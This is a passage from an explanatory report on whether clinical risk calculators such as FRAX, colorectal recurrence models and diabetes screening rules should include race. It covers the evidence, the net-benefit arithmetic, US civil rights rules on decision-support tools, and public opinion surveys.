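Leslie and colleagues also looked for measurements that could replace race. The length of the hip's neck region explained 48% of the gap in major fractures for Black women, but no body measurement explained more than a third of the gap for Asian women. Adjusting for neighbourhood income, diabetes, other illnesses and earlier treatment made almost no difference. This is evidence against the idea that FRAX's race term mainly stands in for current poverty, though neighbourhood income is only a rough measure of a woman's own income.

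The evidence doesn't fit well with a fixed biological difference between races either. Kanis and colleagues report that Black Americans have a much higher fracture risk than Black populations in Africa, and that immigrants to Sweden have fewer hip fractures than people born there. The Asian women in Manitoba came mostly from the Philippines and China. The Philippine version of FRAX came closest to predicting their hip fracture rate but was still off by a factor of about two. Country of origin would be more precise than race, but a doctor would have to choose among thirteen Asian versions and would have no rule for a patient who emigrated as a child.

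Four of the seven researchers on the Canadian study also signed the foundation's defence of race-specific FRAX. Leslie, who led the study, later co-wrote the American task force's report.

### Who would gain or lose treatment

ReachMD's *Evaluating the Impact of a Race-Neutral US FRAX Model* (2025) summarises an analysis that removed race from FRAX and applied the revised model to a national survey of 3,035 adults over 40. The table gives the share of women whose FRAX scores would qualify them for treatment.

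| Women | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| White | 18.4% | 14.9% |
| Asian | 9.3% | 12.6% |
| Hispanic | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Black | 1.9% | 5.2% |

ReachMD describes the change as motivated by equity. But if the fracture rates above are right, a race-free FRAX would withdraw treatment from some white women at higher risk and offer it to other women at lower risk. The drugs also occasionally cause an unusual break in the thigh bone, which Kanis and colleagues report is more common in Asian patients. Many of the changes in treatment would be smaller in practice, because women with a low T-score or an earlier hip or spine fracture qualify anyway.

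Who should get treatment depends on how much harm a fracture does as well as how likely it is, and that harm may differ between groups. *Race, Ethnicity, and Mortality Following Major Osteoporotic Fracture* found that 6.1% of Black women and 5.2% of white women died within a year of a major fracture. After adjustment, Black women's odds of death were 1.42 times those of white women. If every harm of a fracture were greater by the same factor, the treatment threshold for Black women should fall from 20% to about 14%. Pain and disability may not differ as much, so the right adjustment is probably smaller. Either way, the Black woman with a 7.5% risk would still be below the threshold. The same reasoning would raise the threshold for Asian women, whose odds of death were about half those of white women.

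Black women's most obvious disadvantage comes earlier, when doctors decide whom to refer for a bone density scan. ASBMR cites research in which doctors were six times less likely to refer Black women than white women. The race term in FRAX may have contributed. American screening advice used to recommend a scan for a woman under 65 if her FRAX score matched that of an average white woman of 65, and a Black woman's score had to reach that level after being multiplied by 0.43. *What Is New in Osteoporosis Screening and Fracture Prevention* (Lin, 2025) reports that the U.S. Preventive Services Task Force revised this definition of increased risk in early 2025. The Task Force's evidence review had found only limited data on how well fracture calculators are calibrated. Both the old and the new advice recommend a scan for all women of 65 and over, so for them the problem is that doctors don't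 follow it.

The American society can't change FRAX because the Sheffield team owns it. Kanis and colleagues wrote that the team would "reluctantly accommodate" a race-free version if the other main American bone and hormone societies also wanted one. In the meantime, the task force suggests giving Asian, Black and Hispanic patients a range instead of a single figure. A range from 7.5% to 18% would reflect the dispute but would be of little help to a woman deciding whether to take a drug. Researchers seem to be preparing an update of FRAX. The title of *Predictive value of BMD for hip and other fractures* (2026) describes a pooled analysis "to update FRAX", but that analysis is about bone density.

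### When bowel cancer returns

Doctors use scans and blood tests to check whether colorectal cancer has returned after treatment. A model that identifies low-risk patients could spare them some of these tests, but a patient it wrongly labels low-risk may find out too late that the cancer is back.

Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, tested what race adds to models that predict whether the cancer will return. They used the records of 4,230 patients treated by a large Southern California health system between 2008 and 2013. Of these patients, 53% were white, 22% Hispanic, 13% Black and 12% Asian or Pacific Islander. The researchers fitted a model without race, one with race, one in which race could change the effect of other inputs, and a separate model for each group.

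The model without race was less well calibrated for minority patients and missed more of their recurrences. Adding race improved both. These are the shares of recurrences missed:

| | Without race | With race |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic patients | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| White patients | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| Gap | 8.9 points | 1.3 points |

Including race almost closed the gap in missed recurrences between Hispanic and white patients, but mostly because the model missed more recurrences in white patients. The study had 2.4 times as many white patients as Hispanic patients, so the race-aware model missed more recurrences in the two groups combined unless Hispanic patients' cancers came back about four times as often as white patients' did. In exchange, fewer healthy white patients were presumably sent for tests, which may be worthwhile if their risk really was lower. The estimates are also imprecise. The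 share of Hispanic patients' recurrences that the race-aware model missed could plausibly have been between 3.9% and 14.9%, a range that includes the other model's 12.0%.

The two more elaborate models were no fairer than the one that simply added race, probably because the smaller groups contained too few patients. This limits developers' ability to address the complaint that racial categories are too broad, since splitting "Asian or Pacific Islander" into its component groups would leave even fewer patients in each.

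Everyone in the study belonged to the same health system, which reduces differences in access to care but doesn't remove them. Patients who miss appointments have fewer scans, so doctors find their recurrences later or never. If that happened more often in one racial group, the race term would carry this label bias into the predictions.

### Family histories that doctors don't know

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) point out in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* that a model's inputs can also be less reliable for one group. A family history of colorectal cancer is an important warning sign, but a patient can report it only if a doctor diagnosed the relative and the family talked about it. Black families have had less access to diagnosis, so "no family history" on a Black patient's record is weaker evidence of low risk.

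The researchers studied 77,836 adults in the Southern Community Cohort Study with no history of colorectal cancer when they joined. Reported family history predicted cancer better in white participants than in Black participants. A model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the model's fit and its ranking of Black participants by risk. It also put more of them in the high-risk group, which could give them earlier access to screening.

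In a hypothetical example, a white group and a Black group of 1,000 people each include 100 who have a close relative who had the cancer, which doubles their own risk from 1% to 2%. The records include this family history for 90 of the 100 in the white group and 40 of the 100 in the Black group. Among people with no recorded history, 9.2 cancers would be expected in 910 white people (1.01%) and 10.2 in 960 Black people (1.06%). A model without race gives everyone with no recorded history the same risk, which is slightly too low for the Black group. Adding race to the model corrects most of this error.

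The difference in the example is only 5%, although the records missed more than half of the Black families' histories. If a fifth of people had an affected relative and having one quadrupled their risk, the difference would be 30%. Incomplete records therefore matter most for risk factors that are common and strong. Family history of colorectal cancer is neither very common nor a very strong risk factor, and Black Americans also have a higher rate of the disease for other reasons. The race term in the study probably reflected those reasons as well as the missing histories, so we can't tell from the overall improvement how much came from correcting for incomplete records.

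A race term passes on errors in the recorded outcome instead of correcting them, so developers need to know which part of the data is wrong. Using race to correct for a faulty input is also a temporary fix. If clinics start taking better family histories from Black patients, the old coefficient will overestimate their risk until someone refits the model.

### One screening rule for diabetes

Since 2021 the main American guideline has recommended testing adults aged 35 to 70 for diabetes if their BMI is 25 or more. In *Diabetes Screening by Race and Ethnicity in the United States*, Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) asked whether this rule finds people at the same risk in every racial and ethnic group. Using data on 19,335 adults from a national health survey, they estimated how common diabetes was among 35-year-olds with a BMI of 25. They then looked for the BMI at which 35-year-olds in each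 minority group had the same prevalence as white 35-year-olds with a BMI of 25.

| Group | Prevalence at age 35 and BMI 25 | BMI with the same prevalence as white adults at 25 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.4% | 25 |
| Hispanic | 3.0% | 18.5 |
| Black | 3.5% | below 18.5 |
| Asian | 3.8% | 20 |

A BMI of 18.5 is the bottom of the healthy range. If a 1.4% risk is enough to justify testing a white adult, nearly every Black and Hispanic adult of 35 should be tested, and so should most Asian adults, including the slim people the current rule leaves out.

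This is unusually good evidence of a real difference. The survey tested people's blood whether or not a doctor had diagnosed them, so unequal access to diagnosis can't explain the gap. The blood test may exaggerate the gap a little. Bergenstal and colleagues (2017) found that haemoglobin A1c, a standard measure of long-term blood sugar, was about 0.4 percentage points higher in Black people than in white people with the same average blood sugar. The categories are again very broad, since "Asian" includes people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino descent.

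A clinic could find most of these cases without using race by testing everyone aged 35 and over, whatever their weight. It would then test many slim white adults whose risk is too low to justify testing, though this may be acceptable because the blood test is cheap.

### Why better calibration may help so little

In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023), Coots, Saghafian and colleagues estimated how much patients would gain if doctors considered race when deciding whom to test for diabetes. Including race made the risk estimates much more accurate, but the benefit to patients was modest. Their later paper in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* reached a similar result for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Estimates that left out race were badly calibrated for some groups, yet at least 95% of people got the same decision with or without race.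 Most of the others had a risk close to the decision threshold.

If *c* is the cost of a test, *t* the threshold and *r* a person's actual risk, the net benefit of testing is

c × (r/t − 1).

This is zero at the threshold and small close to it.

Suppose a clinic is deciding which of 10,000 adults to test for diabetes, using the earlier risk threshold of 2% (finding one case is worth 50 tests). A race-free model and a race-aware model both recommend testing 5,000 of them, whose average risk is 6%, and not testing another 4,500. They differ on the remaining 500, who belong to a group whose risk the race-free model underestimates at 1.8%, when it is actually 2.5%.

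| | People tested | Cases found | Net benefit, in test costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models agree | 5,000 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Only the race-aware model | 500 | 12.5 | 125 |

Adding race corrects an error of more than a quarter in these 500 people's estimates but increases the programme's net benefit by only 1.25%. The average net benefit of each extra test is only a quarter of the test's cost, but the benefit is large for the 12 or 13 people whose diabetes the clinic finds early. The whole gain goes to one group.

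Coots and colleagues assume that the race-aware estimates are correct and that the burden of a test and the benefit of detecting a case are the same for everyone. They don't count any harm from using race itself. Their finding can therefore support either side. If race adds little benefit, society loses little by removing it, but doing so also helps patients little unless the old race term was wrong.

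### When the benefit is large

The benefit grows when the groups' risks are further apart. If a group's actual risk is *k* times the race-free estimate, a person wrongly placed below the threshold by that estimate has an actual risk of less than *k* times the threshold. The net benefit of testing that person is therefore less than (*k* − 1) times the test's cost. In the example, *k* is about 1.4, so the net benefit of each extra test is at most about 0.4 times its cost. Under the guideline's age and weight rule, an Asian adult just below the cut-offs has about 2.7 times the risk of a white adult at the same point. If 1.4% is the right threshold, each test that these Asian adults miss under the rule would have a net benefit of about 1.7 times its cost.

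When an error goes in the other direction, the net loss can't exceed *c*, the burden of the test or treatment, including side effects, even for someone with almost no risk. In the fracture example, a Black woman with a 10% risk who gets drugs because a race-free calculator puts her above the 20% threshold has a net loss of half of *c*. Losing the same fraction of *c* is trivial for a blood test but could be serious for major surgery or chemotherapy.

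Scarcity can matter even more, as Coots and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a programme has 100 places for 200 patients. A race-free model gives them all a 20% risk, but 100 patients from one group have a 25% risk and 100 from another have a 15% risk. With a treatment threshold of 2%, all 200 should be treated, so race would add nothing if there were enough places. With only 100 places, a lottery would reach about 20 people who have the disease, and a race-aware model would reach 25. If each case is again worth 50 times the cost, the five extra cases are worth 250 times the cost, or 2.5 times for each of the 100 changed decisions. That is ten times the benefit per decision in the diabetes example.

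Horsfall and colleagues point out, though, that even a highly accurate score may not distribute scarce resources equitably. In the example, the race-aware model would give all 100 places to one group and none to the other.

An incorrect race term would also do the most damage here. If the second group's true risk were also 25%, and the figure were 15% only because doctors had failed to record some cases, the race-aware model would exclude the whole second group and find no more disease than random selection would.

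## What the law requires of race-aware tools

An American hospital that keeps a race term has to justify it under civil rights law as well as medically. The main rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in any health programme that receives federal money. For race, Section 1557 relies on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans race discrimination in all federally funded programmes.

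In May 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services added a section on clinical formulas, 45 CFR 92.210, to its Section 1557 regulations. According to the National Law Review, the department's civil rights office became interested in the subject during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it learned of possible bias in the tools in states' plans for rationing care.

### What the 2024 rule covers

The 2022 draft of the rule referred to "clinical algorithms". HHS changed this to "patient care decision support tools" after public comments, according to its *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024). The new term covers anything, automated or not, that supports a clinical decision. It includes formulas, equations, calculators and flowcharts, according to *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, a summary by the law firm Manatt. The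 term therefore covers printed tables with separate columns for Black and white patients as well as machine-learning models.

The section bans discrimination through the use of these tools. It also creates an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure race or another protected trait, and it requires reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool identified. These two duties have applied since 1 May 2025.

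The rule applies to hospitals, doctors and insurers that receive federal money, as well as to HHS and the public insurance marketplaces. HHS decided that payments under Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' visits and outpatient care, count as federal assistance. As the law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes, the rule therefore covers any provider that Medicare pays. The duties apply to whoever uses a tool in patient care, so publishing an equation does not by itself make a medical society subject to them.

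The rule doesn't ban race as an input. Its second and third paragraphs would make little sense if it did, because a hospital can't reduce the risk from a tool it must not use. But the rule also doesn't define when a race term becomes discriminatory, or explicitly exempt accurate ones. HHS has told hospitals that the rule doesn't prescribe particular steps for identifying risks. When it introduced the rule, the department said the duty to mitigate arises when a hospital is "made aware of the potential for discrimination". A hospital would struggle to claim it was unaware of that potential in lung equations, since the main lung societies publicly changed their advice in 2023.

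The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, not their effects. Age and sex count as well as race, so the duty covers many tools that don't use race. The spending-based care-management score that underestimated Black patients' needs used age and sex but not race. A hospital would therefore have to identify it and make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use. The text doesn't limit that risk to discrimination based on the traits a tool measures, so it appears to include racial bias.

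### A hospital with a race-aware lung equation

A hospital that still interprets breathing tests with separate equations for Black and white patients first has to find out where it uses them. The lung laboratory, the occupational health clinic and a family doctor's office may have machines with different settings. For each machine, staff need to know which equation it uses, who enters the patient's race, and what the software does if that field is blank.

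They also need to trace how the result is used, because the same measurement can be abnormal by the equation for white patients and normal by the one for Black patients. If the hospital's doctors order further tests only after an abnormal result, the race recorded for a patient can determine whether that patient gets them.

The most obvious way to reduce the risk is to switch to the race-free equation. That equation still uses age and sex, so all three paragraphs would still apply to it. Switching also creates a new risk, because surgeons in the survey described earlier were less likely to recommend a lung cancer operation for a Black patient when they saw race-free results. A careful hospital would switch and also require an exercise test before a low score could rule out surgery.

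A hospital could instead keep the old equation alongside the new one and print both results for patients near a cut-off, leaving the doctor to weigh them against symptoms and scans. It may have to keep the old equation for some patients, because federal workplace rules still require race-based values in certain programmes. For ordinary diagnosis, a hospital that kept the race term would need evidence that the term helps patients. Such evidence would be hard to find, because race-specific scores have predicted breathlessness and lung disease no better than scores averaged across racial groups.

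If the hospital reviews only Black patients' past test results, it uses race to decide whose results to recheck, as the transplant network did when it corrected waiting times. It could avoid this by recalculating every patient's results and contacting anyone whose result crosses a cut-off. This would find the same Black patients, along with white patients whose diagnosis may no longer apply.

Anyone who believes that they "or someone else" has suffered discrimination can complain to HHS, so a nurse or a patients' group could file a complaint as well as the patient. The civil rights office can investigate and negotiate changes, and the government can ultimately withdraw funding. Patients can also sue over intentional discrimination, as in the class action over kidney waiting time. A patient who sued would probably have to show that the race term had changed their care, not just that an inventory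 of tools was missing.

### Treatment and effect

American law has two theories of discrimination, and they can point in opposite directions for the same tool.

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race, even without hostility. Using a race-aware tool does this explicitly, since changing the race field changes the result. When a government body, or a private institution with federal funding, classifies people by race, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The institution must show that it has a compelling purpose and that its use of race is narrowly tailored, including that no workable race-free method would achieve that purpose.

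In 2023 the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and rejected race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It also criticised the universities' racial categories, including "Asian", as too broad. The ruling was not about medicine, and a hospital could argue that diagnosis is different because giving one patient an accurate estimate takes nothing from another. That argument is weaker for organ allocation, because organs, like university places, are limited. The Court's criticism of broad categories also applies to many clinical tools, such as the American fracture calculator, which uses one multiplier for everyone of Asian descent.

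Disparate impact concerns practices that don't mention race but affect racial groups unequally. In a typical case, the person complaining first shows that a practice has a substantially worse effect on one group. The institution then has to show that the practice serves a legitimate need. Even if it does, the complaint can succeed if another practice would meet the need about as well with less unequal effects. Under this theory, an unequal effect is unlawful only if it is unjustified.

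Diabetes screening shows how the theories conflict. Asian adults of 35 with a BMI of about 20 are as likely to have diabetes as white adults of that age with a BMI of 25. Suppose a clinic tests Asian adults starting at a BMI of 20 and white adults starting at 25. This policy improves care for Asian patients, but a white patient with a BMI of 22 can't get a test that an Asian patient with the same BMI can get.

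Under disparate treatment law, the clinic has to defend its new rule. It has good evidence that the risks differ by race, but it could instead test everyone over 35 regardless of weight. Because the blood test is cheap, a court might decide that the clinic doesn't need to use race.

Under disparate impact, the clinic would have to defend its old rule, because a single BMI cut-off of 25 excludes slim Asian adults who are at higher risk than white adults it includes. The clinic could argue that one cut-off is easier to use, but a patient could answer that testing everyone is easier still. Universal testing would satisfy both disparate impact and disparate treatment law.

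Not every case can be resolved this way. In the bowel cancer study, adding race to the model reduced missed recurrences in Hispanic patients but increased them in white patients. A white patient whose recurrence the race-aware model missed could object that using race contributed to the error, while a Hispanic patient could object that the race-free model missed a much larger share of recurrences in Hispanic patients than in white ones. The hospital could avoid both complaints only by finding a better predictor or following everyone more closely.

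### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The section on clinical tools remains in force as of December 2026. In October 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi struck down only the parts of the 2024 regulations that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. The section on clinical tools is not among the void provisions listed in a notice from HHS (2026), and the department has said it will keep enforcing the protections against race discrimination.

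How actively HHS will enforce these rules against clinical formulas is less clear. It does not appear to have announced a penalty against any hospital over a race-aware calculator. In September 2026, HHS (2026) announced that Duke University's medical school had violated Title VI and Section 1557 in its admissions. That case is weak evidence of how HHS will treat formulas, but it shows that the department is willing to use Section 1557 outside patient care.

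The larger change concerns disparate impact. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact "to the maximum degree possible". The Department of Justice (2025) removed this liability from its Title VI regulations that December. HHS did the same in July 2026, with immediate effect and without first asking for public comment, according to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people.

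HHS argued that the old provisions went beyond Title VI, which it reads as banning only intentional discrimination, and that they encouraged institutions to make decisions by race to avoid trouble. Its civil rights director, Paula Stannard, said the department would not pressure hospitals "to sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". Supporters of disparate impact would reply that the doctrine often exposes harm that nobody intended. For example, developers of the spending-based care score did not need to consider race to produce a racial disparity. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities, but only along with other evidence that discrimination was intentional.

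In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that private individuals can't sue under Title VI over disparate impact. Patients could still ask HHS to act until July 2026. LeadingAge concludes that they now have effectively no recourse under Title VI for disparate impact.

HHS also deleted two provisions that hospitals could have cited to defend their use of race. One let institutions give "special consideration" to race to reach groups that a programme served inadequately, which could have supported the lower diabetes cut-off for Asian adults. The other required affirmative action to overcome an institution's own past discrimination, which could have supported correcting only Black patients' old scores. Both practices are harder to defend now that the provisions are gone.

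The July rule amended only the Title VI regulations, so it leaves open whether Section 1557 covers disparate impact by race. In a 2020 case that HHS cited in the 2024 regulations, a federal appeals court held that Section 1557 takes only the protected traits and the means of enforcement from the older civil rights laws. On that reading, Title VI's restriction to intentional discrimination need not apply to Section 1557. The opposing argument is that race claims under Section 1557 must be enforced through the means available under Title VI, which since 2001 have not included private suits over unequal effects. HHS is unlikely to argue for the broader reading while the executive order is in force.

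The order threatens the duties concerning race-aware tools much less, because a race input is an explicit classification. The 2024 rule treats race inputs as a possible source of harm to patients, and the department's present leadership objects to racial sorting in general. A hospital that wants to avoid legal risk therefore has more reason to drop a race term than to keep it, even where keeping it would give minority patients more accurate results.

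### What software developers must disclose

A hospital can look up the coefficients in a published lung or kidney equation, but it often can't see how a commercial risk score is calculated. A second federal rule, known as HTI-1, was meant to help by creating disclosure requirements. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies electronic health record software, issued the rule in January 2024 (ONC, 2024).

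From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to show users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists some of them, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, what data it was trained on and how well it performed. The law firm Mintz (2024) explained that information from the developer would let a hospital learn whether a tool relied on race, which the hospital needs to know under Section 1557.

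ONC's final rule, issued in October 2026, eliminated these disclosures, which the agency calls AI "model cards". ONC had proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removed only 14 and revised seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. According to the law firm Reed Smith, ONC's reasons at the proposal stage for dropping the cards were that they had no demonstrated clinical usefulness and did not fit the White House's policy of deregulating AI. Under ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the main changes take effect 60 days after publication, in late December, so the old requirement still applied at the start of December.

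Doctors may well have ignored the cards, which had existed for less than two years. But the cards shouldn't be judged only by their usefulness to doctors, because a hospital's legal staff could use them too. The hospital still has to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, while the developer will no longer have to provide the information through certified software. A large health system can demand the information in a contract, but a small hospital may have to accept the developer's refusal. HHS would then have to decide whether asking counted as a reasonable effort.

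### State law

The federal changes don't alter state civil rights laws, some of which still cover unequal effects. California bans race discrimination, including practices with an unjustified disparate impact, in programmes that receive state money, and individuals can sue to stop it. A patient in California may therefore have a claim over a race-free tool even though Title VI no longer supports such a claim.

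In August 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked the heads of 30 hospitals which decision tools they used and what they had done about racial bias in them. In January 2025 his office issued legal advice saying that the state's discrimination laws apply to AI in health care, but the advice created no new duty to list race-aware tools.

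## The general arguments for removing race and for keeping it

Whether a race term is lawful is a separate question from whether it improves care. The disputes over particular tools reflect a broader disagreement about whether race belongs in medical formulas at all. Critics argue that race is a social category, that race terms make unequal health look natural, that patients with the same results deserve the same care, and that race terms damage trust. People on both sides tend to assume that deleting the race field makes a tool race-blind, but often it doesn't.

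### Race as a social category

The simplest argument for removing race is that it is a social category with no biological basis, and a medical formula should contain only facts about the body. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Race is Not Biology*, kidney specialist Deidra Crews defends the claim that race isn't biological by pointing out that no blood test can show that someone is Black. She also argues that race should play no part in a kidney test because it makes no biological difference to the kidneys. That doesn't settle whether the kidney equation should include race, because two people with identical kidneys can have different creatinine levels.

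Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani reject the second premise in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (2022). They argue that a predictor only has to be associated with the illness, whatever the reason for the association. Britain's heart disease score already includes neighbourhood deprivation, which is as much a social measure as race is.

They prove their point in a simple model. A doctor has to choose between treatments A and B for patients who have the same test results but different recorded races. Let *p* be the average chance of illness among these patients and *p*_z the chance among those of race *z*. U(1, t) is the value of treatment *t* to someone who has the illness, and U(0, t) its value to someone who doesn't. At risk *p*, treatment *t* is worth on average

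V_t(p) = p × U(1, t) + (1 − p) × U(0, t).

Plotted against risk, each treatment's value is a straight line. A doctor who always picks the better treatment follows whichever line is higher, and that path bends upwards where the lines cross. The average height of a path that bends upwards is never less than its height at the average risk, so

average of max[V_A(p_z), V_B(p_z)] ≥ max[V_A(p), V_B(p)].

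The left side is the average result when the doctor uses race, and the right side is the average when the doctor doesn't. The difference is the share of patients whose best treatment changes, multiplied by their average gain. In the earlier example, with risks of 12% and 6% and a treatment threshold of 10%, half the patients gain 0.2 units each, where one unit is the harm of treatment. Using race therefore raises the average result by 0.1 units per patient.

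The proof assumes that the risk estimates are accurate and that the race a doctor enters for a patient is the one researchers would have recorded. Manski and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch in recorded race would require a more complex analysis, which they don't attempt.

In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, Jessica Cerdeña, a critic of race-based medicine, called this omission vital. Doctors must either judge a patient's race themselves or ask, and the answer may not match how other people treat the patient, which can also affect health. David Jones cited Barack Obama, who identifies as Black but has a white mother and no West African ancestry. Jones linked the kidney race term to a gene variant from West Africa, but the term came from differences in creatinine. His example is still a problem for any race term that stands in for ancestry.

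In a more general reply that Manski quotes, the health economist Andrew Briggs finds it hard to deny that the best decisions use every predictor associated with the outcome. But he adds that "race is not the same as every other covariate in our arsenal", because it stands in for many other factors, often social ones.

When an association between race and health has social causes, it can change from one society or decade to another. High blood pressure is common among Black Americans but, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine, not among West Africans today. Heart disease scores in the United States and Britain have usually adjusted Black men's risk in opposite directions. The old childbirth calculator's deduction for Hispanic women now looks much too large.

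Other terms go out of date too. The older heart equations came to overestimate risk for nearly everyone, but no one argued for removing cholesterol from them. So this argument justifies regular checks against recent local data, not a ban on race. Race terms need these checks more than most, because researchers rarely know what race stands for in a formula.

### Making unequal health look natural

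Critics also want race removed because they think adjusting for it leads doctors to see racial differences as natural, so that nobody tries to find or remove the causes. A race term could then help to preserve an inequality even if its predictions were accurate. In a passage that Johns Hopkins Medicine quotes, the three critics who began the present debate in 2020 warned that doctors may come to see disparities as "immutable facts rather than as injustices that require intervention". Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making*, want decision tools to take account of structural racism and living conditions instead.

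Manski and colleagues reply with a second version of their model, which adds an earlier period. In that period society can spend an amount *C* on prevention and lower a group's later risk of illness from *p*₀ to *p*₁. Prevention here includes medical care but also measures such as a higher minimum wage or environmental policy. If V(p) is the best result a doctor can achieve for a patient with risk *p*, prevention is worth paying for when

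V(p₁) − V(p₀) > C.

Whatever society decides, the patient already has a given risk by the time the doctor sees them, and the doctor does best by using all the information about that risk. For example, if an insurer refuses to pay for a modern insulin regimen for a patient with type 1 diabetes, the doctor is right to prescribe an older one that the patient can afford, and can still campaign for better coverage.

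This shows that a doctor can use race in treatment and still work to remove the causes of unequal health. But it doesn't address the critics' main claim, which is that a race term makes people less likely to find out *p*₀, *p*₁ and *C*, because society in the model already knows them.

It is hard to tell from the cases whether using race discourages the search for the causes it stands for. American laboratories used a race term in kidney tests for about two decades, and the kidney task force called for much wider use of cystatin C when it dropped race, which fits the critics' account. But the developers of the childbirth and infant infection calculators removed race without finding out what it had stood for, so removal doesn't guarantee a search for causes either. Manski told The EDU Ledger that better measures of genes and environment might replace race in perhaps twenty years. Jones answered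 that people had been saying so for twenty years without working hard on it, because "it's so easy just to use race".

Race-specific estimates can also expose inequality. Manski and colleagues cite Kanis and colleagues, who make this argument about fractures. Researchers can identify undertreated groups by comparing how many people qualify for drugs with how many get them, but they need accurate risk estimates to know who qualifies.

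The critics' argument is strongest for reference values, such as race-specific lung function standards, which can make harm from pollution or poverty look normal. A heart disease risk score that is higher for Black patients has nearly the opposite effect, because it flags their extra risk for treatment.

### Same results or same risk

Both sides accept that doctors should treat like cases alike. Manski quotes a version of this principle from the economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz, that people "who are in all relevant senses identical should be treated identically". The two sides disagree about what is relevant. Critics of race terms consider two patients alike if they have the same age, sex and test results, so they see a formula as unfair if it sends those patients to different care because of race. Defenders consider patients alike if they have the same risk, and see a formula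 as unfair if it gives the same score to people with different risks.

The kidney equations illustrate the conflict. The 2021 equation gives the same score to patients with the same test results. Williams defends the 2009 equation, which came closer to giving the same score to patients whose kidneys work equally well.

Manski and colleagues use an invented example to show what equal care can cost. A patient's health depends on the dose of a drug, *t*:

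Black patients' health = 8 − (t − 4)²

White patients' health = 10 − (t − 2)²

| Policy | Black patients' dose | White patients' dose | Black patients' health | White patients' health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | −8 | 6 |
| Best dose for each group | 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| White patients' best dose for everyone | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Average dose, if 80% of patients are white | 2.4 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 9.8 |
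| Dose that makes health equal | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.75 | 7.75 |

Giving everyone the average dose, instead of giving each group its best dose, widens the gap in health from 2 points to 4.4. The average is close to white patients' best dose because they are the majority. A race-free formula fitted mostly to white patients can go wrong in the same way. A dose of 3.5 closes the gap but leaves both groups worse off than their own best dose would.

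Someone who cares about equality for its own sake might still choose 3.5. Manski and colleagues describe a patient with "strong disparity aversion", who would rather both groups get the worse of two treatments than be the only one to get the better one. They suspect that some calls to remove race come from a preference like this. That seems an unfair description of most critics, who doubt that the race-based estimates are right and aren't asking anyone to accept worse care.

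The example also depends on researchers knowing the best dose for each group. Suppose the figure of 4 came from bad data and the best dose for Black patients was really 2, as for white patients. Separate dosing would then lower Black patients' health from 8 to 4. The best reason for treating people with the same results alike is that it protects against such errors. The case for going by risk is stronger when the risks are well established and the decision concerns only the patient's own treatment. Paulus and Kent think much of the reluctance to use race in medicine comes from decisions such as bail and loans, where everyone wants the same answer.

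### Trust, and what patients say they want

One argument for removing race is that patients who discover it changed their score may trust their doctors less, and people who distrust doctors may delay care or ignore advice. On this view, hospitals should drop race terms even if their predictions become somewhat less accurate. Manski and colleagues ask which of two health systems fully informed patients would join if the systems differed only in whether their prediction models used race. They don't claim to know the answer.

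*Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (Diao, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reports a YouGov survey of 1,750 American adults from September 2024. After weighting, 79.8% preferred that their doctor use all available information, including race, and 20.1% preferred that the doctor leave race out. The share who wanted race left out was higher among Black (28.8%) and Hispanic (30.4%) respondents than among white (17.1%) and Asian (17.2%) ones, but it was a minority in every group.

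The question's wording probably contributed to the 79.8%, since few people would want their doctor to ignore available information. When asked whether they agreed that there were "no circumstances" in which a doctor should use their race, only 49.7% of respondents disagreed, while 22.0% agreed and more than a quarter did neither. Firm support for using race is therefore closer to half than to four-fifths.

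The other large survey, reported in *Multinational Public Opinion on Race, Ethnicity, and Algorithmic Reform in Medicine* (Adibi, Le and colleagues, 2026), covered 994 adults in 43 countries in January 2026. In both surveys, respondents said how they would feel about different inputs in a hypothetical cancer risk calculator. The table shows the share who were uncomfortable with each input.

| Input | United States | 43 countries |
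|---|---|---|
| Race or ethnicity | 8.8% | 12.9% |
| Postcode or ZIP code | 22.3% | 32.6% |
| Income | 39.3% | – |

These answers are a problem for reformers who want to replace race with measures of deprivation, as the PREVENT heart calculator partly does with its optional index. People may dislike telling a hospital their income or fear that insurers will see it. They may also not have thought about what race would be a proxy for.

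Support for using race was weaker when Adibi, Le and colleagues asked about real tools. For lung, kidney and heart calculators, between 40.0% and 47.6% of respondents preferred the race-specific version, and between 16.7% and 28.2% preferred the race-free one. The share who felt that the race categories didn't represent them well ranged from 22.1% for the fracture calculator to 42.9% for the heart calculators.

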